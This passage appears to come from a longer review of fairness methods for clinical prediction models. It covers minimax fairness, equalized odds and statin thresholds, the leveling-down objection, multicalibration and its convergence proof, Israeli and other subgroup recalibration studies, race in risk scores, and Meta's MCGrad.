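In the X-ray experiment, none of the three methods that focus on the worst-predicted group significantly outperformed simple data balancing on any measure. ARL and JTT seemed to produce worse models with poorer calibration, and GroupDRO made no significant difference. Such methods should be safer, because they are designed to reduce an error rather than a gap. Balancing sometimes did better than ordinary training or separate models.

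Later results are similar. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six strategies on another large set of chest X-rays. Some strategies alter the images to hide signs of a patient's age or sex. The six did not differ significantly in how much accuracy varied between groups. For the worst-predicted group, the original model and balanced sampling were among the best, and one of the image-altering methods was the worst.

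In Tan and colleagues' benchmark of image classifiers, GroupDRO scored lower than ordinary training on the worst-predicted group in five of seven comparisons. The differences were less than two points in either direction.

One possible reason is that giving a group more weight adds no information about it. If a large network already classifies nearly all of a group's training images correctly, there are few errors left for the extra weight to correct. The group may need more images, or more accurate diagnoses for its existing images.

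These results are evidence against the available training methods more than against minimax fairness as a standard. A hospital can still compare finished models by their error in the worst-predicted group, and in the X-ray experiment it would often have chosen the model trained on balanced data.

### When minimax fairness costs the majority something

Minimax fairness minimizes the highest group error, so no group has a higher error than it would under an available rule that equalizes errors. Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M²FGB*, credit this guarantee, called "no unnecessary harm," to Martinez and colleagues.

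The guarantee compares the minimax rule only with equal-error rules. Compared with ordinary training, a minimax rule can still harm the majority. Suppose a hospital has 9,000 majority patients and 1,000 minority patients, and can choose among four models:

| Model | Error in the majority | Error in the minority | Patients misdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% | 20% | 1,100 |
| Minimax, first version | 13% | 17% | 1,340 |
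| Minimax, second version | 15% | 17% | 1,520 |
| Equal error | 18% | 18% | 1,800 |

Both minimax models are better than the equal-error model for both groups. But compared with ordinary training, the first minimax model misdiagnoses 30 fewer minority patients and 270 more majority patients. Under the minimax criterion, the change would count as the same improvement even if it misdiagnosed 600 more majority patients, because the criterion depends only on the highest error rate, and the majority's would still be below the minority's 17%. A hospital could reasonably accept some harm to the majority to help a group it has long served badly, but it would probably want to limit that harm.

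The criterion also cannot choose between the two minimax versions, since the highest error is 17% in both. The second version harms 180 more majority patients and helps nobody. Pereira and colleagues address this by including the overall error in what the model minimizes:

(1 − λ) × overall error + λ × highest group error

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the overall error is 11% under ordinary training and 13.4% under the first minimax version. By the formula, ordinary training is best when λ is below about 0.44, and the first minimax version is best when λ is higher. The second minimax version is never better than the first, and ties with it only when λ is 1.

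The majority does worse because one model has to serve both groups. If the hospital could use the best model for each group separately, the error could be 10% for the majority and 17% for the minority. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least ruling out any model that the hospital could improve for one group without making it worse for another. That would exclude the second minimax version and the equal-error model, but the hospital would still have to choose between the other two.

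### Equalized odds and the decision to prescribe statins

Zhang and colleagues also warn that equalizing error rates can change the risk level at which a doctor acts. An experiment on statins, which lower cholesterol, shows how large the change can be.

American guidelines from 2019 base the decision to prescribe statins on a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke, or dying of heart disease, in the next ten years. They advise doctors to consider a moderate or high dose when the risk is above 7.5%, and a high dose when it is above 20%. These thresholds come from clinical trials that compared the benefits of treatment with side effects such as diabetes.

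Researchers used data on 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 to build three versions of a risk score. The first had no fairness requirement. The second recalibrated the first version's scores, adjusting them separately for Black women, Black men, other women and other men so that they matched the observed frequencies in each group. Other researchers have extended recalibration to large collections of subgroups. The third version added a penalty for differences in error rates at the two thresholds.

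| Version | Actual risk of people scored at 7.5% | Actual risk of people scored at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated for each group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 4.2% | 43.6% |

With the equalized-odds version, a doctor who followed the guidelines would start considering statins for people whose risk was only about 4%, but would not classify people as high-risk until their actual risk was about 44%. The plausible range for the second figure is roughly 33% to 54%, and even the lower end is far above the intended 20%.

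The penalty made error rates more similar. At the 7.5% threshold, the standard deviation of the false positive rates across the four groups fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. The model still ranked people by risk almost as well. Given one person who went on to have a heart attack or stroke and one who did not, it ranked them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 83% without the penalty. But its scores became less accurate as estimates of risk, and correcting them afterward would probably bring back the differences in error rates. In the X-ray experiment, the models also lost much of their ability to tell patients apart.

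It is less clear whether the lower starting point would hurt patients. The 7.5% threshold reflects expert judgment. If the experts had considered one new case of diabetes to be as bad as one heart attack or stroke, the benefits and harms of a moderate dose would have balanced at a risk of about 2.5%, so some people with a 4% risk might gain from a statin. But if 7.5% is too high, a guideline committee can lower it openly after reviewing the medical evidence. The equalized-odds penalty changed it as a side effect of matching error rates, and moved the 20% threshold in the opposite direction.

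Recalibration had drawbacks too. It nearly doubled the standard deviation of the false negative rates at the lower threshold, from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. At the higher threshold, it made the scores less accurate for some groups. Among Black men scored at 20%, the actual risk was about 17% before recalibration and 27% afterward. The researchers suggested that they had too little data, since they used only a tenth of the sample for recalibration and few people had such high scores. The experiment supports recalibrating at the 7.5% threshold, which affects many more decisions, but not automatically for every group and threshold.

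### The leveling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the leveling-down objection against the view that equality makes an outcome better. If that view is right, an outcome improves in at least one respect when the better-off lose something and nobody gains. Many people find this hard to believe. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of abolishing public housing because not everyone can have it.

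In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen applies the objection to medical predictions. A hospital's test for whether a tumor is malignant is 99% accurate for the majority and 95% accurate for a minority, and nobody can improve it for the minority. The hospital can make accuracy equal only by misdiagnosing four more of every 100 majority patients. Thomsen thinks there is no moral reason to do this, so unequal accuracy cannot be what makes a predictor discriminatory.

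Other kinds of parity have similar counterexamples. If tumors are malignant more often in one group, a hospital with a perfect test could reach demographic parity only by misdiagnosing some patients. Thomsen also considers a requirement that false alarms make up the same share of errors in both groups. If untreated cancer kills majority patients but not minority patients, the hospital has good reason to accept more false alarms in the majority, and equalizing the shares would mean missing more of the fatal cancers.

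Thomsen proposes judging predictors by the harm they cause, which explains why equality looks attractive in some cases. When two groups have the same base rate, for instance, unequal diagnosis rates suggest that the test is misdiagnosing someone. When the base rates differ, unequal diagnosis rates no longer indicate harm, so the reason for equalizing them disappears.

The cancer drug example in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* is a stronger case against parity, because parity can hurt the group it is meant to protect. The drug adds 0.4 healthy years of life for patients without side effects and takes away 0.4 for patients with them. Minority patients are more likely to have side effects because researchers did not recruit a representative group of patients for the clinical trials.

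Suppose there are 100 patients in each group. In the majority, 60 have an 80% chance of avoiding side effects and 40 have a 30% chance. In the minority, 30 have an 80% chance and 70 have a 30% chance. Treatment gives the patients with good prospects an average of 0.24 healthy years and costs the others 0.16. If the hospital treats the patients with the best prospects first, the results are:

| Policy | Treated in the majority | Treated in the minority | Healthy years gained, majority | Healthy years gained, minority |
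|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone who can expect to benefit | 60 | 30 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| Parity at 30% | 30 | 30 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Parity at 45% | 45 | 45 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Parity at 60% | 60 | 60 | 14.4 | 2.4 |

No form of parity helps the minority. A hospital that wanted equal treatment rates with the smallest total loss would choose parity at 60%, and the minority would bear the whole loss.

According to the thesis, demographic parity in effect treats the drug as equally good for everyone who receives it. The thesis suggests that the hospital could instead aim for the best expected result for the worse-off group, which here means treating only the 30 minority patients who can expect to benefit. The original injustice would remain, because the drug would still work less well for people whom researchers failed to study.

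### What defenders of equality can reply

Some philosophers accept that leveling down improves an outcome in one respect. Most of them also care about people's welfare, so they can say that making a cancer test worse is slightly good because it reduces inequality but very bad overall. That position is consistent, but it gives a hospital no reason to make the test worse.

Thomsen adds that egalitarians usually care about how people's whole lives compare, and the accuracy of one test may be a poor guide to this. If the minority in the cancer example is richer and healthier than the majority, making the test worse for the majority increases the inequality that egalitarians care about. A rule that requires equal accuracy applies in the same way whether the minority is better or worse off than the majority.

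A different defense, called deontic egalitarianism, is that equality concerns how institutions should treat people, not which outcomes are better. On this view, a hospital may wrong minority patients by offering them a less accurate test, especially if it never tried to develop a better one. A defender does not have to say that misdiagnosing more majority patients improves the world, so Parfit's original objection does not apply. But in Thomsen's version, the question is whether the hospital has any reason to misdiagnose those patients. A defender could answer that the hospital's duty is to stop neglecting the minority, and that a worse test for the majority does nothing to fulfill this duty.

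Leveling down may even make the disrespect worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite *Palmer v. Thompson*, a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. The closure gave Black and white residents the same access, but it also showed that the city would rather have no pools than shared ones. A hospital that weakened the majority's test instead of investing in the minority's could seem to make a similar choice.

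Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that taking something from an advantaged group can be justified when it removes an unfair advantage in competing for something scarce. This could apply to college admissions, where one applicant's advantage can keep another from getting a place. It rarely applies to diagnosis, because a correct result for a patient in the majority group does not make results less accurate for patients in the minority group.

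Equality measures are more useful in practice as warnings. Mittelstadt and colleagues think they help identify groups that a system may be harming, and object mainly to using them to decide which model to deploy. The X-ray experiment supports this distinction. After finding that the models did badly for older patients, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the diagnoses in the data were reliable. Software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, so a radiologist on the team read 1,200 of the reports it had labeled No Finding.

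The label was correct only 64% of the time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or race, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40, the same pattern as in the models' performance. Some of the age gap may come from bad labels, although older patients also tend to have several conditions at once, which makes their reports harder to classify. A penalty for unequal error rates would have hidden this pattern, and it would have equalized how often the models disagreed with unreliable software, not how often they misdiagnosed patients.

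A strict equality rule might still push developers to fix such problems, which was part of Hardt and colleagues' case for equalized odds. A company that can't sell its model until the gap closes has a reason to pay for better data. But it can close the gap more cheaply by making the model worse for the majority. The rule works as intended only if it forbids this or if the buyer notices the loss in performance.

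Defenders can also point out that an equality rule does not require making anyone worse off. In an example from Mittelstadt and colleagues, a system for predicting lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers begin by reclassifying as high-risk the Black patients whose low-risk predictions the system is least confident about. This finds more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. They continue until the benefit of finding more cancers no longer justifies the extra scans. If a gap remains, they can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk, but they could stop before that step.

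Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring minimum rates instead of equal ones. A hospital might require a model to find at least 80% of cancers in every group, even if the rates differ between groups. The developers then have no reason to lower a rate that is already above the minimum. However, raising a group's true positive rate without better information also produces more false alarms. In the earlier example with 10,000 patients, raising the minority's rate from 70% to 80% by flagging people at random would find 10 more sick people and falsely flag 270 healthy ones. Using a detailed risk score to choose whom to flag would produce fewer false alarms, but someone would still have to decide how many are acceptable.

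A minimum rate can also be too low. If the hospital required only 70%, the test would pass, and nobody would have to ask why it finds 90% of cases in the majority but fewer in the minority. So it makes sense to keep measuring the gap even when the hospital uses a minimum rate to decide which models to allow.

The gap in error rates alone does not show which groups gained or lost. Pereira and colleagues illustrate this with four hypothetical groups whose error rates are 5%, 8%, 10% and 12%. If a developer raises the first rate to 7%, the gap between the best and worst groups falls from seven percentage points to five. The model looks fairer, although one group is worse off and the others are unchanged.

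Developers of medical models still rely heavily on gaps between groups to measure fairness. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) measures the gaps in accuracy and error rates among eight groups defined by sex, ethnicity and age. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) penalizes a gap of this kind during training. Both also measure overall performance, which would show a large loss for everyone but might barely change if only one small group did worse. To find out whether a correction helped anyone, a hospital needs each group's error rates from before and after the correction.

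## Clinical risk scores corrected for every subgroup

The statin study corrected a heart risk score for four groups defined by race and sex. A hospital could correct it for thousands of overlapping subgroups, such as poor men over 70 and immigrants with diabetes. Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated in every subgroup in such a collection. Like calibration within groups, it belongs to the performance-based family.

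### Why a few large groups are not enough

A score can be calibrated in a large group and still tell a doctor nothing about the people in it, as when a bank scores every member of a group at the group's average. Checking several large groups may not expose the problem. Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of four kinds of patients, with these chances of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years:

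| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| Immigrants | 4% | 10% | 7% |
| Everyone | 7% | 7% | 7% |

A score of 7% for everyone is calibrated among men, among women, among immigrants and among people born in the country, but it is wrong by three percentage points for every patient. Half of the patients have a risk of 10%, yet a doctor who uses this score and considers statins only above 7.5% would consider them for nobody. The error becomes visible only when someone checks a combination of groups, such as immigrant women.

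Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration to rule out this kind of error. Let p be a person's true probability of the outcome, given all the recorded information, and let C be the collection of subgroups. A score is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every subgroup S in C and every score level v,

| (average of p among members of S with score v) − v | ≤ α

With a tolerance of 0.02, patients with a score of 10% must have an average risk between 8% and 12% in every subgroup. The full definition exempts a small share of each subgroup because some scores may apply to very few of its members.

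The protection depends on which subgroups are in the collection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues have in mind all the reasonably large subgroups that a simple computation can pick out from the data, such as every combination of four recorded attributes. These subgroups need not involve race or sex. The collection cannot include every possible set of people, because the score would then have to match each person's true probability, which no realistic amount of data could reveal. Multicalibration also does not help people whom the records do not distinguish from others. If a hospital records only a patient's ethnicity, giving everyone the average risk for their ethnic group satisfies the requirement.

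### Finding the errors and shifting the scores

The algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose repeats one correction:

1. Find a subgroup and a score level where the average prediction differs from the actual rate by more than the tolerance.
2. Add the difference to the scores of those people, keeping every score between 0 and 1.
3. Search again with the new scores, and stop when no such subgroup is left.

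Suppose a clinic has 400 older women, 100 older men, 100 younger women and 400 younger men. The older women have a risk of 20% and everyone else has a risk of 10%, but the clinic's score is 10% for everybody. The collection contains only two subgroups, older patients and women. The last column gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between a person's score and true probability.

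| Correction | Older women | Older men | Younger patients | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.0040 |
| Older patients: add 8 points | 18% | 18% | 10% | 0.0008 |
| Women with a score of 18%: add 2 points | 20% | 18% | 10% | 0.00064 |
| Older patients with a score of 18%: subtract 8 points | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The first correction improves the scores of older women but makes the scores of older men, which had been right, wrong. The third correction fixes the men's scores, even though the collection does not include older men as a subgroup, because by then the older women have moved to a different score and the only older patients left at 18% are men.

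A real hospital does not know anyone's true probability, so it counts outcomes. If 130 of 1,000 people in a subgroup with scores near 10% have a heart attack, it raises their scores by about three percentage points. It also sorts the scores into bands, since few patients have exactly the same score, and it skips combinations of subgroup and band that contain too few people to judge.

A search through thousands of subgroups will also find some whose rates are off by chance. Among 100 patients with a true risk of 10%, 7 or 13 heart attacks would not be surprising. The hospital could use new patients for every correction, but it would soon run out. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead adapt a technique from data privacy that lets the hospital safely reuse the same records. It adds noise so that no correction depends too heavily on any one person's record. The number of patients needed grows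 only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so going from a thousand subgroups to a million roughly doubles it.

### Why the corrections come to an end

Since the subgroups overlap, it might seem that correcting one could spoil another forever. The proof that this cannot happen uses the mean squared error. If a person's score is x and the algorithm adds d to it, the squared error changes from (p − x)² to (p − x − d)². The reduction is

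2d(p − x) − d²

The algorithm chooses d to be the average of p − x among the people it corrects. Averaged over those people, the reduction is therefore

2d × d − d² = d²

If they make up a share w of the population, the mean squared error for the whole population falls by w × d². A gap of 0.1 that affects 2% of people gives

0.02 × 0.1² = 0.0002

The mean squared error is always between 0 and 1, so at most 1 ÷ 0.0002 = 5,000 corrections of this size are possible, regardless of their order or how much the subgroups overlap. Keeping scores between 0 and 1 does not change this limit, because it can only move a score closer to the true probability.

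The limit is often much lower. If the algorithm starts by giving everyone a score of 50%, nobody's score is off by more than 0.5, so the error starts at 0.25 or less and the limit is 1,250 corrections. The clinic in the example started with an error of 0.004, which allows at most 20 corrections of this size. But a hospital that wants to remove gaps of one percentage point affecting 0.1% of its patients has a worst-case limit of 10 million corrections.

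The proof also extends to imperfect estimates. If the hospital's estimate of the gap d is off by e, the correction reduces the error by w × (d² − e²). With a true gap of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.15, the reduction is 0.00015, compared with 0.0002 for an exact estimate. A correction helps as long as the mistake in the estimate is smaller than the gap.

### What happens to accuracy

The same calculation shows why multicalibration does not conflict with accuracy. Each correction lowers the mean squared error, so a hospital that starts with an accurate score ends with one at least as accurate by this measure. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, apart from a small allowance for the tolerance, the squared error falls by at least as much as the mean squared change in the scores, so a correction that changes the scores a lot must also improve them a lot. The hospital can check this on new patients.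 Chance adds to the error measured against actual outcomes, but changing the scores does not affect that part, so this error falls by the same amount on average.

Balance-based requirements can make a good risk score less accurate. When base rates differ between groups, even the true probabilities usually give unequal error rates, so a hospital with a nearly perfect risk score may have to move its scores away from the true probabilities to equalize those rates.

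Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is rare in the general population but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Equalizing error rates could require the company to understate the risk for Ashkenazi customers, which would help nobody. But the company should not rely on ancestry alone. Multicalibration would require it to learn what distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk people within each population, even if the false positive rate stayed higher among Ashkenazi Jews.

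A supporter of equalized odds could answer that the departure from the true probabilities is sometimes deliberate. People may be less likely to repay a mortgage because past discrimination lowered their incomes, and a bank may have reason to favor them anyway. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the bank could apply such a preference to a multicalibrated score. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues similarly advised colleges to predict as accurately as possible first and decide about fairness afterward.

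The accuracy guarantee also has a weakness, because it covers only the average over everyone. A subgroup left out of the collection can lose accuracy while the score improves overall. If older patients had been the only subgroup in the clinic example's collection, the algorithm would have stopped after the first correction. The mean squared error would have fallen by 80%, but the older men's scores would have ended up eight points too high.

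### Two risk scores and a million Israeli patients

Doctors often use a risk score on a population very different from the one researchers developed it on, so medical scores are a natural test for the algorithm. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) tested an adapted version on the records of Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health care organization. They corrected two widely used scores: the Pooled Cohort Equations, an American formula for the risk of a heart attack or stroke, and FRAX, which estimates the risk of a fracture caused by weak bones.

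The researchers formed subgroups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, which gave them hundreds of combinations. According to a review by Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, each subgroup had at least 5,000 people. The researchers used 70% of the data to make the corrections and the other 30% to test them.

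Both scores were well calibrated for the population as a whole but poorly calibrated in many subgroups. For each subgroup, the researchers calculated a ratio that compares predicted with actual risk and should equal 1. The table shows the range of this ratio across the middle three-fifths of subgroups in the project's early results, and the reduction in its variance in the final results.

| | Heart score | Fracture score |
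|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,021,041 | 1,116,324 |
| Range before correction | 0.81 to 1.49 | 0.87 to 1.25 |
| Range after correction | 0.97 to 1.07 | 0.95 to 1.03 |
| Reduction in variance across subgroups | 98.8% | 94.3% |

Variance is a squared quantity, so these reductions mean the typical spread fell to about a ninth of its original size for the heart score and about a quarter for the fracture score. The corrected scores also ranked patients by risk at least as well as the original ones.

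This is strong evidence that good overall calibration can hide large errors, and that an organization with enough data can remove most of them. But the table is a weaker test than multicalibration because it compares only averages for whole subgroups. The figures could look perfect even if everyone in a subgroup had the same score. Barda and colleagues also had no data from another institution and did not study whether the corrected scores led to better treatment.

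In a later study from the same group, *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) corrected models on one population and tested them on another. They used multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement than multicalibration, under which a score only has to be right on average in each subgroup. One experiment tested the models on patients from a different place and time, and another simulated the effects of migration. On the new populations, the corrections still reduced the average error across subgroups by 72% and its variance by 71%.

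Clalit had already used such corrections in March 2020, when it wanted to know which members were most likely to die if they caught COVID-19 but had no records of COVID-19 patients to learn from. The algorithm can work without individual records because each correction needs only the average rate in a subgroup. Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020) started with a score for severe respiratory infection or sepsis and adjusted it until it matched published COVID-19 death rates by age and sex (*Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*).

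Clalit's staff telephoned the members with the highest scores to warn them, and doctors used the scores when deciding whether a patient could stay out of the hospital. The researchers later checked the scores against 4,179 confirmed cases, 143 of whom had died. A threshold of 5% flagged 15% of the patients, including 88% of those who died. The criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention caught 98% of the deaths but flagged 40% of the patients.

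### Small subgroups and unexplained errors

Corrections have made less difference where data are scarcer. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. They used 160,016 visits to a general hospital in Boston and 22,222 to a children's hospital there. They corrected one version of the models for race or ethnicity and for gender separately, and another for combinations such as Asian women. The table shows the average calibration error in the combined subgroups, in percentage points.

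| | General hospital | Children's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| Each attribute separately | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Combinations of attributes | 6.5 | 8.0 |

Correcting for combinations worked better at both hospitals, and the models' overall ability to rank patients hardly changed. But the remaining errors were far above the one-point tolerance the researchers set for the algorithm, perhaps partly because some subgroups were tiny. The children's hospital had only 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, too few to correct the predictions or measure their error accurately. The Israeli minimum of 5,000 people avoids this problem, but it leaves smaller minorities without a correction of their own.

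A hospital may also fix a subgroup's average without learning why it was wrong. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticizes mathematical adjustments made without considering the cause of the error. One example is the Framingham score for heart disease, which was developed in a mostly white population. It overestimated the risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. In both cases researchers adjusted the score to fit the new population without discussing why it had failed.

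The cause of the error can matter for individual patients. Suppose the scores at one clinic are too low because some of its blood pressure monitors give low readings. Raising all the clinic's scores by two points would fix the average, but scores would then be too high for patients measured with a good monitor and still too low for the rest. The clinic should replace the faulty monitors, but multicalibration would help it find them only if the records showed which monitor the nurse used for each patient.

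### Whether a medical score should use race

Correcting a score for racial groups requires using each patient's race, and many doctors and researchers think medical scores should leave race out. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) summarize these objections in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*. Race is a social category, and its links to health largely reflect racism and unequal living conditions. Including it in a formula may encourage doctors to treat it as a biological cause. It also means judging patients by the average of a broad group that may have little in common with them. Patients of different races may then receive different care despite having the same symptoms and test results. Some American hospitals have removed race from their kidney function formulas for such reasons.

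The best answer to the dispute may be to measure what race was standing in for. Khor and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes replaced race with other information without losing accuracy for any group, as in newer formulas for kidney function and for urinary tract infections in children. The American Heart Association took a similar approach to heart risk. The Pooled Cohort Equations have separate formulas for Black and white patients, but the PREVENT equations, which the association introduced in 2023 as a successor, omit race and include kidney function. Doctors can also add a measure of neighborhood deprivation.

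New information can replace race in a risk score only if it explains the difference in risk between groups. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient have identical records apart from race, but the risk for patients with that record is 12% if they are Black and 8% if they are white. A score that leaves out race must give both patients the same number, so it is wrong for at least one group. If the difference comes from neighborhood deprivation, adding deprivation to the score solves the problem. If it comes from something nobody has measured, a hospital has to choose between a score without race and a score that is calibrated for each race.

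Khor and colleagues tested the effect of leaving race out of risk models for 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at Kaiser Permanente Southern California. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could monitor high-risk patients more closely. The model without race was well calibrated overall, but for Black patients it tended to overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones. Including race largely corrected this, although the estimates are uncertain because the study had only 554 Black patients.

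The effect on decisions was mixed. The researchers used a threshold of 5%, because missing a recurrence is much worse than an unnecessary test. Each cell in the table gives the result without race, then with it. "Net benefit" weighs the recurrences that the model finds against unnecessary monitoring, as a percentage of the best possible result.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
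|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 3.1%, 7.9% | 8.3%, 7.0% | 12.0%, 9.2% | 10.0%, 1.6% |
| False positive rate | 69.1%, 64.1% | 65.0%, 74.9% | 70.0%, 75.7% | 64.4%, 81.9% |
| Net benefit | 62.7%, 60.4% | 72.5%, 70.9% | 65.2%, 66.2% | 65.7%, 67.5% |

The cancer returned in 9.5% of white patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other groups. Including race therefore lowered white patients' scores and raised everyone else's. Based on these rates and the size of each group, each model would miss about 34 recurrences. The model with race would miss about ten more among white patients and nine or ten fewer among the others than the model without race. It would also recommend slightly more unnecessary monitoring overall.

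Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by several measures, and that removing it can harm minority patients. Their results support this for calibration and for missed recurrences. The highest false negative rate in any group fell from 12.0% to 9.2%, which meets the aim of minimax fairness if missed recurrences are what matters. But the gap in false positive rates between the best and worst groups grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Net benefit also fell slightly for Black patients even though their calibration had improved, which shows that a better-calibrated score does not always lead to better decisions at a particular threshold.

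The researchers also tried a separate model for each group. These models did worse than the single model that included race, probably because each group had too few patients. In a small dataset, a limited correction may be safer than one that treats every group as a different population.

Removing race from a risk score does not always reduce the care that minority patients receive. The American version of FRAX uses race, and a task force found "little justification" for doing so. Kanis et al. reply in *Race specific FRAX models are evidence based and support equitable care* that African Americans are half as likely to break a hip as white Americans of the same age, sex and bone density. ReachMD's *Evaluating the Impact of a Race-Neutral US FRAX Model* (2025) reports that a version without race would make more Black, Hispanic and Asian patients and slightly fewer white patients eligible for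 treatment, with a net change of less than 5%.

If Kanis et al. are right about the risks, the version without race would overestimate the fracture risk of many Black patients, and some of them would take a drug they are less likely to need. People who worry that doctors already undertreat Black patients might still prefer that mistake to the opposite one. In the cancer study, however, leaving out race led the model to miss more recurrences in minority patients. A general rule for or against using race would therefore help minority patients with some diseases and harm them with others, so it makes sense to check each score separately.

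### Correcting a score without listing the groups

Multicalibration has been slow to spread outside research, partly because someone has to list the subgroups. The original algorithm also takes longer as the list grows. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that a faster search is possible only if the set of subgroups has a helpful structure. In general, quickly finding a badly calibrated subgroup is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing whenever some rule in a given set does clearly better. Computer scientists believe no fast method exists for many rich sets of rules.

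*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses in hundreds of its models. An engineer names the relevant features, such as age and country, but does not have to define groups such as "adults in the US." Decision trees then sort people with a series of yes-or-no questions. Standard software chooses the questions that most reduce the model's error. People with the same answers form a subgroup, and the tree shifts their scores together.

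The existing score is one of the features, so a question can also be whether a person's score is above 20%. This lets the trees find a subgroup at a particular score level, as the original algorithm does. Each round changes the scores, so the software builds new trees using the new scores. It stops when another round would increase the error on data it has set aside. If the first round does not help, it leaves the model unchanged.

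Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with the original algorithm on 11 public datasets. They measured the strongest evidence of miscalibration in any group, separately for many automatically generated groups and for a short list of groups chosen in advance. For the generated groups, MCGrad reduced this measure by an average of 56% and the original algorithm by 1.4%. For the short list, MCGrad reduced it by 54% and the original algorithm by 36%, even though only the original algorithm had direct access to the list. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction and the original algorithm about 5,000.

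Meta then tested MCGrad on models already in use. The existing correction, Platt scaling, adjusts all scores with a single curve, regardless of group. In live tests of 27 models, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24, and Meta adopted it for those. On another platform, the researchers tested 120 models using log loss, a measure of error that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of them, and for 80.3% of 65 models in a second period.

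Most of the gains were small, with a median improvement in log loss of 1.4% in the first period and 0.9% in the second. In the second period, a tenth of the models got worse by at least 1.75%. When the researchers examined some of the models that got worse, they mostly found mistakes by engineers, such as training and testing a model on different populations. The results support the claim that correcting subgroups usually does not reduce accuracy. They are weaker evidence about fairness, because the measurements on Meta's models combine all users and do not show which groups gained.

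### When there is little left to correct

Some models may not need such a correction. In 2024 Hansen and colleagues published a benchmark, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, that covered tabular data, images and text. They found that models with good overall calibration tended to be fairly well calibrated in subgroups even without correction. Correction helped more when a model was initially poorly calibrated, and ordinary calibration methods sometimes achieved much of the same improvement.

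The proof that the algorithm stops offers a possible reason. Whenever a subgroup's scores are off by d on average, shifting them reduces the squared error by w × d². If a developer has already found the lowest error among a wide range of rules, including rules that make such shifts, no large average errors of this kind remain. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, note that many common training methods produce some degree of multiaccuracy in this way. Also calibrating the scores for the whole population takes little extra data or computing, and they prove that the combination has several of the theoretical benefits of full multicalibration, which needs more of both.

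Tax and colleagues used the same short lists of groups as Hansen and colleagues and also checked many more groups, but they started with a simple statistical model, which leaves more errors to correct. Their results still fit the pattern. On a dataset of medical visits, the starting model showed little sign of miscalibration, and MCGrad reduced the measure by only 2.8%.

The heart score applied in Israel, by contrast, was developed on American patients, with a fixed formula that ignored socioeconomic status and immigration. Clalit's patients differed from those Americans in many ways. A hospital that uses an older score from another country therefore has much more to gain from correcting subgroups than one that has just trained a flexible model on its own patients. Either hospital can check how much it would gain by comparing predictions with outcomes in each subgroup before changing any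 scores.

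## Groups that overlap: when one rule can serve them all

A hospital that corrects a risk score for thousands of subgroups still has to give each patient a single score, even if she belongs to dozens of them. Overlapping groups cause the same difficulty whenever a decision maker tries to predict outcomes for each group as well as the best available rule for that group. If no one belongs to more than one group, a bank can simply use the best rule for women on women and the best rule for men on men. But suppose the bank also wants to predict as well as possible for immigrants. The best rule for women might approve an immigrant woman whom the best rule for immigrants would refuse, and the bank can follow only one of them.

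The bank could use a separate rule for every combination of groups, but 20 yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million combinations, most with few or no people to learn from. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that this method performs poorly when there are many groups.

### Balance across many subgroups

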